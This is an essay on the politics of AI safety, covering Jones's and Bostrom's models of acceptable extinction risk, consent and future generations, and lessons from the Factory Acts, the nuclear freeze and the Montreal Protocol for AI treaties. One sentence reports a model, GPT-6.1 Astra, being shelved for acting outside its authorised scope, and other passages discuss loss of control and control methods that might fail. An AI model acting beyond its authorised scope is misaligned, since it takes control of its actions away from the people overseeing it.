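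Even outside evaluation protects different people depending on what the evaluators look for. A hiring system could stay under human control and still discriminate against qualified women.

### Safety for whom?

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave a speech in London the day before she attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" People who warn of existential risk speak of humanity in general, while automated decisions about welfare or jobs mostly hurt people who are already badly off. Wang thinks the term "AI safety" lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. Preventing mass casualties and preventing discrimination are separate requirements, and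 a model could meet either one and fail the other.

Some critics are harsher. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report the charge that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Müller and Spielkamp call the focus on extinction an "illusion of neutrality" in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so putting it first looks impartial, but it also gives other people's claims lower priority. They add that companies lose nothing by worrying about extinction, because their profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

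The last point looks weaker now. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model acted outside its authorised scope, so a developer can now lose a product through poor control.

The usual reply to the wider criticism is that extinction would kill everyone, including the woman in Harris's example. According to Bristow and colleagues, people who fear loss of control see a policy that deals only with present harms as futile, because it leaves the larger danger in place. The reply is right that everyone would die, but that doesn't settle how much money and attention each danger should get. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues consider one of the root disagreements. They also find that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies.

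There is also little sign that extinction is a particular worry of the well-off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. As in the Seismic Foundation's poll, existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results measure what moves people rather than what would harm them, but they give little support to the idea that rich and poor rank the dangers in opposite ways.

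Sharing a danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. In the racing model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when competitors deploy their systems, because each would suffer the same loss from it whether they went first or let a rival do so. This result is even bleaker than those of the two-firm games, in which a shared pause could become attractive if the firms feared winning enough.

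### How much risk a person would accept

People who would die in the same disaster can still disagree about whether to risk it. Suppose someone values only her own years of life. She expects *L*<sub>0</sub> more years without advanced AI and *L*<sub>1</sub> if it succeeds, and if it fails she dies at once. She gains from accepting a risk *x* as long as (1 − *x*)*L*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *L*<sub>0</sub>, which means

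*x* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>.

In an invented example, successful AI would add 40 years to anyone's life. A retired woman who expects 10 more years would then have 50, so she accepts a risk of up to 1 − 10/50, or 80 percent. A student who expects 50 more years would have 90, so he accepts up to 1 − 50/90, or about 44 percent. If the real risk were 60 percent, she would want to go ahead and he would want to stop.

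Few people would take either gamble, because they care about more than their own years. Suppose the woman counts the life of her grandson, who expects 70 more years, equally with her own. Together they have 80 years without AI and 160 with it, and her limit falls to 50 percent. But if the student does the same for his mother, who expects 10 more years, his limit rises to 57 percent. Concern for family can therefore make a person more or less cautious.

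Concern for future generations has a larger effect. If each of them values humanity's survival as much as another 350 years of their own life, the limit becomes 40/(*L*<sub>1</sub> + 350), which is 10 percent for the woman and 9 percent for the student. They now nearly agree, because the difference in their ages matters little compared with the 350 years they both add.

This calculation assumes that humanity would survive without AI and that AI would do nothing for later generations. If AI could also prevent a nuclear war, for example, both limits would be higher.

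*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains why a parent might treat extinction differently from her own death. If she dies young, her children can still use what she saved for them, but extinction would kill them too. A greater risk of extinction therefore gives her more reason to spend now. The paper concludes that acknowledging this risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

### Jones on wealth and extinction

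AI might make people richer as well as longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction these gains would justify. His simplest model works as follows.

1. Each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone.
2. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and humanity has survived with probability *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>.
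3. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.
4. Another year of AI costs *δv*(*c*) in expected lives and brings *g* in growth. Society should therefore continue until *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Jones assumes very fast growth of 10 percent a year and, for illustration, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. Society should then continue until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

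If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing (log utility), a year of life gains value slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, already less than 6, and society should stop at once.

The answer changes even at the lower risk if extra wealth loses value faster. Economists measure how fast it does so with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for log utility. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures even infinite wealth would raise the average American's wellbeing by only a sixth. In that case, society should run the AI for about four and a half years and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction.

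In a second model, society chooses once between using AI, with all the risk coming at the start, and never using it. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| How fast wealth loses value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

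Longer life matters so much in the last column because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does when people already have a lot. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine, unless one accepts something close to log utility. Under log utility, infinite wealth would justify almost any chance of extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

Jones's formula also gives different results for rich and poor people. With *γ* at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone living on $20,000 a year should want the AI to run for about 11 years, and someone on $80,000 should want to stop immediately. But this assumes that AI makes both of them richer at the same rate. If the profits stay with shareholders in California, a poor farmer in Malawi bears the risk and gets no growth, so the same formula implies that he should refuse any risk.

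Other economists have reached results that favor caution. In one case in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses in development. He later found a coding error, and the corrected results favored some pauses that the original results had not.

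### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people take extinction from AI seriously, so his latest work surprised many of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing.

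He begins with the rule from the example of the woman and the student. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If people stopped ageing and died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they would live about 1,400 years. Under that rule, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, so the limit depends almost entirely on how much the medicine extends life.

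Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk, since launching today and never launching are not the only options. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the research raises people's chance of surviving the launch by more than the year's ordinary deaths reduce their chance of living to see it. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. On his basic formula, the average person should wait about nine years and then accept a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

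Under the same formula, someone who expects to live 10 more years should wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 50 should wait about 11 years. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, and thinks the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. He expects concern for relatives to change little overall, since the old and the young worry about each other.

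Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years so that researchers can test the system itself. Most people could probably accept a few months of outside evaluation at that stage. A treaty that delays superintelligence for decades is much harder to present as being in everyone's interest, because many people alive today would die in the meantime.

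Bostrom does not treat his models as a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. But his models have a serious weakness even as a guide to what living people want, because they treat a 19 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 19 percent of people. Most of us would find it monstrous to accept the second in exchange for longer lives, and the first could also end humanity. Jones's models make the same assumption, and he admits that many people would disagree and want a lower limit on acceptable risk.

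In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and reduces people's preferences to their own wellbeing. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to risk everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

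A majority vote would not remove the conflict of interests, since healthy voters could outvote the dying. But most of us think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger without her consent than to delay a treatment that nobody has invented yet, and that is a reason to ask more of people who want to launch.

A developer's willingness to risk death is a poor substitute for the consent of everyone else at risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even larger risk. So an ageing chief executive might fear extinction and still want to launch too soon.

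### Future people and excluded countries

Future people can't authorise anyone or complain afterwards, so someone alive has to judge what they would want. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews the work of public bodies and can make recommendations to them but can't overrule them. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, so living people still decide who speaks for future people.

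Even an honest representative might not know what to recommend. Jones calculated how the acceptable risk changes when society gives much more weight to the future, assuming infinite wealth and *γ* of 2. It falls from about 7 percent to 3 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from about 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too.

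But this compares using AI now with never using it. If the same medicine could arrive 30 years later with less danger, people born in 2200 would lose almost nothing. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely. A representative of future people should therefore usually favour waiting, as long as the wait makes AI safer and doesn't turn into a permanent ban.

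The danger is that such a representative could claim an unlimited mandate. Müller and Spielkamp complain that multiplying even a small risk by an endless number of future lives makes every present concern look trivial. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that hardly anyone would accept decades of devastating losses for benefits calculated over a billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. We don't need such a forecast to know that extinction would prevent any future generations from existing. But like Lukács's workers, future people can't tell their representative that he is wrong, so it would be safer to let him take part in the decision without giving him the power to block it.

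People in countries without frontier developers can speak for themselves but have little say. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so even if everyone in both countries agreed to build superintelligence, they would fall far short of Haggstrom's majority. Safety campaigners also can't assume that the other four-fifths want a slowdown, because poor people may have the most to gain from cheap medicine and faster growth.

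They also have reason to doubt that the benefits will reach them soon. Rich countries bought most of the early supply of Covid vaccines, and many poor countries had to wait. A government such as Malawi's might reasonably support an agreement to slow AI development if it also guaranteed access to whatever medicines AI produces. The government could speak for Malawians on this far better than Anthropic could, but it would still be asking for something Malawi in particular wants.

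### What a better survey would ask

Existing polls can't show how far people's interests agree, because most ask about AI without mentioning what people would give up if it were delayed. In an older American survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who disagreed, some thought other problems mattered more, and 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The people who rejected that idea disagree about the facts and may want the same things as everyone else.

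*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents choose between two proposed rules. Each rule aims to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, and applies either nationally or internationally. The combinations vary at random. Respondents also say how much they expect AI to affect them and whether for better or worse, so researchers can check whether people who expect to be worse off prefer different rules. But respondents don't learn how many years choosing safety might delay a cure for a disease.

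A better survey would specify both the wait and the risk, so that people couldn't disagree about the facts. Respondents might choose between launching now, with a 5 percent chance that everyone dies and a treatment for dementia in five years, and waiting ten years, with a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and the treatment in fifteen. Researchers would vary the numbers and ask people of different ages, incomes and states of health in many countries. If the old, the sick and the poor chose to wait about as often as healthy young Americans did, a slowdown would have a good claim to serve the general interest. If they mostly chose to launch, its supporters would be speaking mainly for people who have less to lose by waiting.

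The researchers should ask patients rather than their families or doctors. In a 1998 study that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated their reluctance to give up time.

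## What kept earlier safety demands alive

Even if nearly everyone wanted a slowdown, most of them would soon be thinking about something else. People disagree about what would keep the demand alive after that. Those who favour unions or a mass movement mostly rely on a group with its own reasons to keep pressing, while those who favour states rely on what a campaign leaves behind, such as salaried inspectors and laws with deadlines. Three earlier demands offer some evidence, because the public lost interest in each of them at least once: the British limits on factory hours, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

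### The Factory Acts

Before 1833, Parliament passed several laws to limit children's hours in mills but voted no money to enforce them, and Marx calls them a dead letter. An 1831 Act limited workers under 18 to 12 hours a day but had no procedure for enforcement, according to the UK Parliament's history. The 1833 Act created salaried inspectors, four at first, who answered to the Home Secretary. It barred most textile mills from employing children under 9 and set a daily limit of 8 hours for those under 13 and 12 hours for those under 18.

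Mill workers had campaigned for more, and their Short-Time Committees wanted a ten-hour day. The committees copied their organisation from the Methodists and chose the witnesses for a parliamentary inquiry into the mills, according to The Peel Web, a history website. Their best-known leader was Richard Oastler, a Tory who managed an estate in Yorkshire. He paid for much of the campaign himself and went to prison for debt. Some manufacturers helped too, including John Fielden, an MP who later took the Ten Hours Bill through Parliament.

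The campaign weakened after 1834. Oastler turned to fighting the new Poor Law, and some sympathetic MPs were ready to settle for eleven hours, as the history blog richardjohnbr (2011) recounts. The inspectors kept working and found that owners were evading the Act with "relays". A mill could legally employ young people at any time within a 15-hour day, so owners started, stopped and restarted each child at different times, and an inspector couldn't tell how long any of them had worked. Reformers in Lancashire wanted the law to stop the mills' engines at fixed hours, which would have been much easier to check. Oastler agreed with them but didn't dare ask for it.

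In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they could not enforce the law against relays. Owners who had obeyed it also complained, because rivals who broke it had an unfair advantage. Parliament responded with an Act that used a public clock to count every young worker's day from when the first one started, and extended the 12-hour limit to women.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 reduced that limit for women and for workers aged 13 to 18. By then workers' agitation was at its height, and many Tories were angry with the manufacturers, who had just won repeal of the duties on imported grain. Marx thought these Tories supported the bill partly for revenge. The bill had failed by ten votes in 1846, according to Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*, but passed easily a year later.

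The law's hardest test came almost at once, when trade was bad and the government had imprisoned the Chartists' leaders. By Marx's account, employers cut wages by at least a quarter where they could and pressed workers to sign petitions against the Act. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, had workers questioned and found that about 70 percent still wanted ten hours. Many owners then went back to relays. In August 1848 the Home Secretary advised inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to think that young people were working beyond the legal limit. The inspector for Scotland complied, but his English colleagues went on prosecuting.

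The factory inspectors mostly lost their cases because many of the magistrates were mill-owners. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge helped acquit another owner who had used a relay scheme that Eskrigge had devised, then introduced the scheme in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, won the magistrates' support in only one, and gave up. In February 1850 a higher court ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act was too weak to forbid relays.

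Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire then held threatening meetings, and the inspectors warned the government that class hostility had become dangerous. Some owners also wanted a clear law, because magistrates in one county allowed what those in the next forbade. That August Parliament limited women and young people to working between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. This ended relays for them, but in exchange they had to work half an hour longer on weekdays. Three years later Parliament closed the remaining loophole for children.

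The inspectors defended the law while the workers were weak, until the courts defeated them and the workers rescued it. Marx gave most of the credit to the workers, who he thought had to unite "as a class" to make Parliament act. But much of his evidence comes from the inspectors' reports, without which Parliament would have known far less about relays.

Marx also explained why owners could not limit hours by themselves. Overwork wore out the workers on whom all owners depended, but an owner who could easily replace them had little reason to spare them. Some owners, like the Staffordshire potters, asked for a law when private agreement failed. In 1871 manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten hours temporarily because cotton was expensive. The richer firms, which spun cotton as well as weaving it, used the pause to take business from the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their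 workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered them money to do it.

Some owners may have gained from regulation from the start. The economist Howard Marvel argued that the 1833 Factory Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, which needed long hours to make up for days when the stream ran low. The number of children in textile mills fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*, although new machinery may explain some of the decline. By the 1860s, owners who had fought the limits were boasting that their mills were much better than unregulated workplaces.

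### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign had far more supporters than the Short-Time Committees but left much less behind. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind a single request that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The groups had been asking the United States to stop first. According to the historian Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg thought most Americans would agree if both countries had to stop.

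She was right about public opinion. In November 1980, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Wittner estimates that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982, while Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a textbook extract, puts the crowd at 750,000. That autumn, ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties voted on the freeze, which won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About 18 million people voted, 60 percent of them in favour, according to the campaign group Nukewatch. National polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent. The AFL-CIO and 25 national unions also endorsed the freeze.

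But the ballot measures were not binding, and Congress was less enthusiastic. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by 204 votes to 202. It passed a weaker resolution in May 1983, by 278 to 149, and a few weeks later voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. Members could therefore please both the campaign and the Pentagon. The Republican Senate rejected the freeze in October 1983 by 58 to 40.

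The movement declined quickly after that. President Reagan had proposed a defence against missiles in March 1983, which gave frightened voters another hope. News coverage fell sharply after 1983, and Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had adopted the freeze. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group. Thompson had hoped that a danger to everyone could sustain such a movement, but few of those who marched in 1982 kept marching.

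Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Wittner argues that it forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began declaring that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met Western campaigners often and said antiwar organisations had influenced his thinking. In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' medium-range land-based missiles.

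Other historians think Wittner gives the campaign too much credit, because it had lost most of its influence by the time the two countries negotiated. Reagan had also proposed in November 1981, before the freeze campaign reached its peak, to give up medium-range missiles. Gorbachev needed to rescue the Soviet economy, and he could praise Western peace groups without conceding anything. The campaign probably made it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, but there is little reason to think it could have produced one without a willing Soviet leader.

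The campaign's best claim to lasting influence may be the 1992 law that suspended American nuclear tests. Senator Mark Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the freeze resolution, co-wrote that law, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since. The 1987 treaty also lasted long after the marches, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases for 13 years. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and no movement on the scale of the freeze campaign defended it.

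### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company lobbied against regulation in the meantime. The promise also left DuPont to decide which research was credible, much as Anthropic decided whether its own pledge to pause still made sense.

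Consumers forced the first change. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and the US government then banned most uses of CFCs in sprays. People seem to have thought this solved the problem. Public interest faded, and new scientific reports lowered the estimates of the damage. DuPont, which had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes, stopped funding it. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

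In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They couldn't yet prove what had caused it, but the hole frightened people far more than a gradual decline had, and American officials called for deep cuts. The following year DuPont came out in favour of international limits, an example of what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The company expected strict American regulation anyway and preferred a treaty that bound its European rivals too. It also saw a chance to make money, because CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them.

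The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required CFC production to fall by half by the end of the century. Six months later a scientific panel found that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily, because of the science. This is partly true, but the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years, and it knew that governments would soon tighten the rules.

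The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the original trade rules, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of products that contained them. A refrigerator manufacturer in a country that refused to join could therefore lose its customers abroad. Non-members that could show they followed the same limits were exempt. In 1990, after poorer countries objected that they had caused little of the damage, the richer members set up a fund to help them switch from CFCs.

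Competition then made the rules stricter. DuPont had bet partly on HCFCs, which harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do, while its British rival ICI moved faster towards HFCs, which don't harm it. European governments began to call for earlier limits on HCFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) traces the difference between the American and European positions to these commercial strategies. Some customers moved faster than any chemical company wanted. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to skip cleaning them, and no longer needed a substitute from DuPont.

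Profit did not lead everyone to comply with the treaty. By 2018 it had banned new production of CFC-11 worldwide for eight years, and most people had stopped thinking about the ozone layer. But scientists at NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, noticed that emissions had risen about 25 percent above their earlier level. They and a second monitoring network traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

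The treaty's members took up the matter within months. The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (2021) reports that China sent inspectors to all 16 factories that made a key ingredient and installed equipment to monitor their production. Global emissions fell by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019. But the monitoring that exposed the illegal factories was limited. Dialogue Earth points out that scientists could not have located them if they had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in most of Africa.

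### What remained when attention fell

The table compares what each demand had to rely on when the public lost interest. It separates the years before and after the Montreal Protocol because DuPont behaved so differently in the two periods.

| | Factory hours | Nuclear freeze | CFCs before 1987 | CFCs after 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who felt the harm every day | Mill workers | None | None | None |
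| Officials with a duty to check | Factory inspectors | None | National regulators only | Treaty bodies and government scientists |
| Firms that gained from a common rule | Some mill-owners | None | None yet | Large chemical companies |
| What happened | The law survived, with concessions | The demand faded | The demand stalled | The rules grew stricter |

The nuclear freeze campaign is the clearest warning for AI campaigners. It had more support than AI safety has ever had, but none of the three things in the table. A freeze resolution came with no staff, so campaigners had to start again each time Congress considered a new missile. Arms companies stood to lose from a freeze, and it would not have shortened anyone's working day.

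The ozone treaty shows that a demand can last without a social class behind it. Nobody felt the ozone layer thinning the way child workers felt a fourteen-hour shift. But officials alone were not enough. American regulators proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, and the proposal stalled until the ozone hole appeared and DuPont changed its position.

Before 1987, DuPont dropped its work on CFC substitutes when attention faded. After the Montreal Protocol was agreed that year, it spent more on them every year, and in 1991 it urged the US government to speed up the ban. The treaty seems to have given DuPont a reason to support it, though the evidence against CFCs also became much stronger and may explain some of the change. The case suggests that campaigners shouldn't look only for a group that already wants their rule, because a well-designed rule can give people a reason to defend it later,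 as the factory laws eventually did for some mill-owners.

When the courts and the Home Secretary turned against the law, only the mill workers could frighten Parliament into repairing it. An inspectorate works best against firms that break the rules, but it needs outside help when the government stops supporting it.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Frontier AI moves much faster than any of these cases. Parliament took 20 years to turn the 1833 Act into limits that inspectors could enforce properly, and the ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a company can build a frontier data centre in about four months, and American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The factory inspectors complained about the 1833 Act for about ten years before Parliament amended it, and an AI law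 that kept a known loophole for that long would be useless.

Members of the ozone treaty can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds all of them, without waiting for each parliament to ratify the change. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, but governments may hesitate to give a majority of other countries control over a technology that could decide wars.

Checking compliance would be harder too. NOAA could detect a hidden factory from air samples taken thousands of kilometres away. Outsiders can also detect a large data centre from its power use, but they can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

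Even an inspector who got inside might check the wrong thing. Many proposals would limit the computation used to train a model, because it is fairly easy to measure. Finke points out that models would keep improving under such a limit, since developers also find better data and methods. A company could obey the limit while its models became more dangerous, just as mill-owners obeyed the wording of the 1844 Act and ignored its purpose. Some researchers propose giving each country a key to the others' AI hardware, so that any country could halt development. This resembles the Lancashire demand to stop the engines, and governments may be as reluctant to ask for it as Oastler was. Finke thinks that without such keys, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

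The biggest difference is probably that frontier AI has no safe substitute. A refrigerator with the new chemicals kept milk just as cold. Customers buy frontier AI because it can do many kinds of work without supervision, and that same ability makes it dangerous if people lose control of it. A hospital can use narrow software to find tumours, but such software can't do the range of work a company wants from an AI employee.

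The nearest equivalent to DuPont's HFCs would be a reliable way to keep a powerful AI model under control. A developer that found one first would have the same reason as DuPont to want a law requiring it, and banks and insurers might support the law. Careful testing would still be wise. HFCs solved the ozone problem but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and a control method that passes every test today might fail with a more capable model.

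*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the ozone treaty depended on clear scientific agreement, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that countries don't agree about AI's risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. This disagreement may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. Those governments had a frightening event to respond to, and the industry expected regulation anyway. The Hugging Face breach was much less frightening, and American developers need not fear a strict federal law while Trump refuses to consider one.

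An AI agreement would also need a way to end, because many people want the medicines that advanced AI might bring, whereas hardly anyone wants CFCs back. Finke examined several earlier treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Countries could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. The organisation's staff might be slow to recommend ending an agreement that funds their jobs, and developers would spend the last year lobbying against renewal and preparing to race.

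### Evidence to look for

If a continuing group matters most to keeping a safety demand alive, some organisation should keep pressing for limits on frontier training through two or three years without a serious incident, even after it has won what its own members need. The American Federation of Teachers would be a good test. If it secured bargaining rights over classroom AI and a tax on AI profits, and still put money and votes behind a pause, that would suggest an interest in safety as durable as the mill workers' interest in shorter hours. AI researchers are less promising, because their leverage may disappear within a few years.

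Inspectors would deserve the credit if a body such as the European AI Office kept finding and punishing violations after newspapers had lost interest. The most telling test would come if its political superiors at the European Commission told it to go easy on American developers for the sake of a trade deal. Its officials could carry on, as Horner did, or give way, as his Scottish colleague did. If they carried on, it would also matter whether the courts supported them, and whether anyone outside protested if they lost.

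Commercial interest is the easiest explanation to test, because companies leave records of their lobbying. A developer that wants common rules only while it leads should lose interest in them when it falls behind. If Anthropic lost its lead and still lobbied for an enforceable duty to stop, its support would look more durable than if it only wanted to protect its position. The evidence would be even better if such a law passed and several developers then asked the regulator to tighten it, as DuPont did in 1991. If they instead asked for exemptions, they would be following the Victorian silk manufacturers, who told Parliament that limiting children's hours would close their mills, won special treatment, and kept some of it for more than 30 years.
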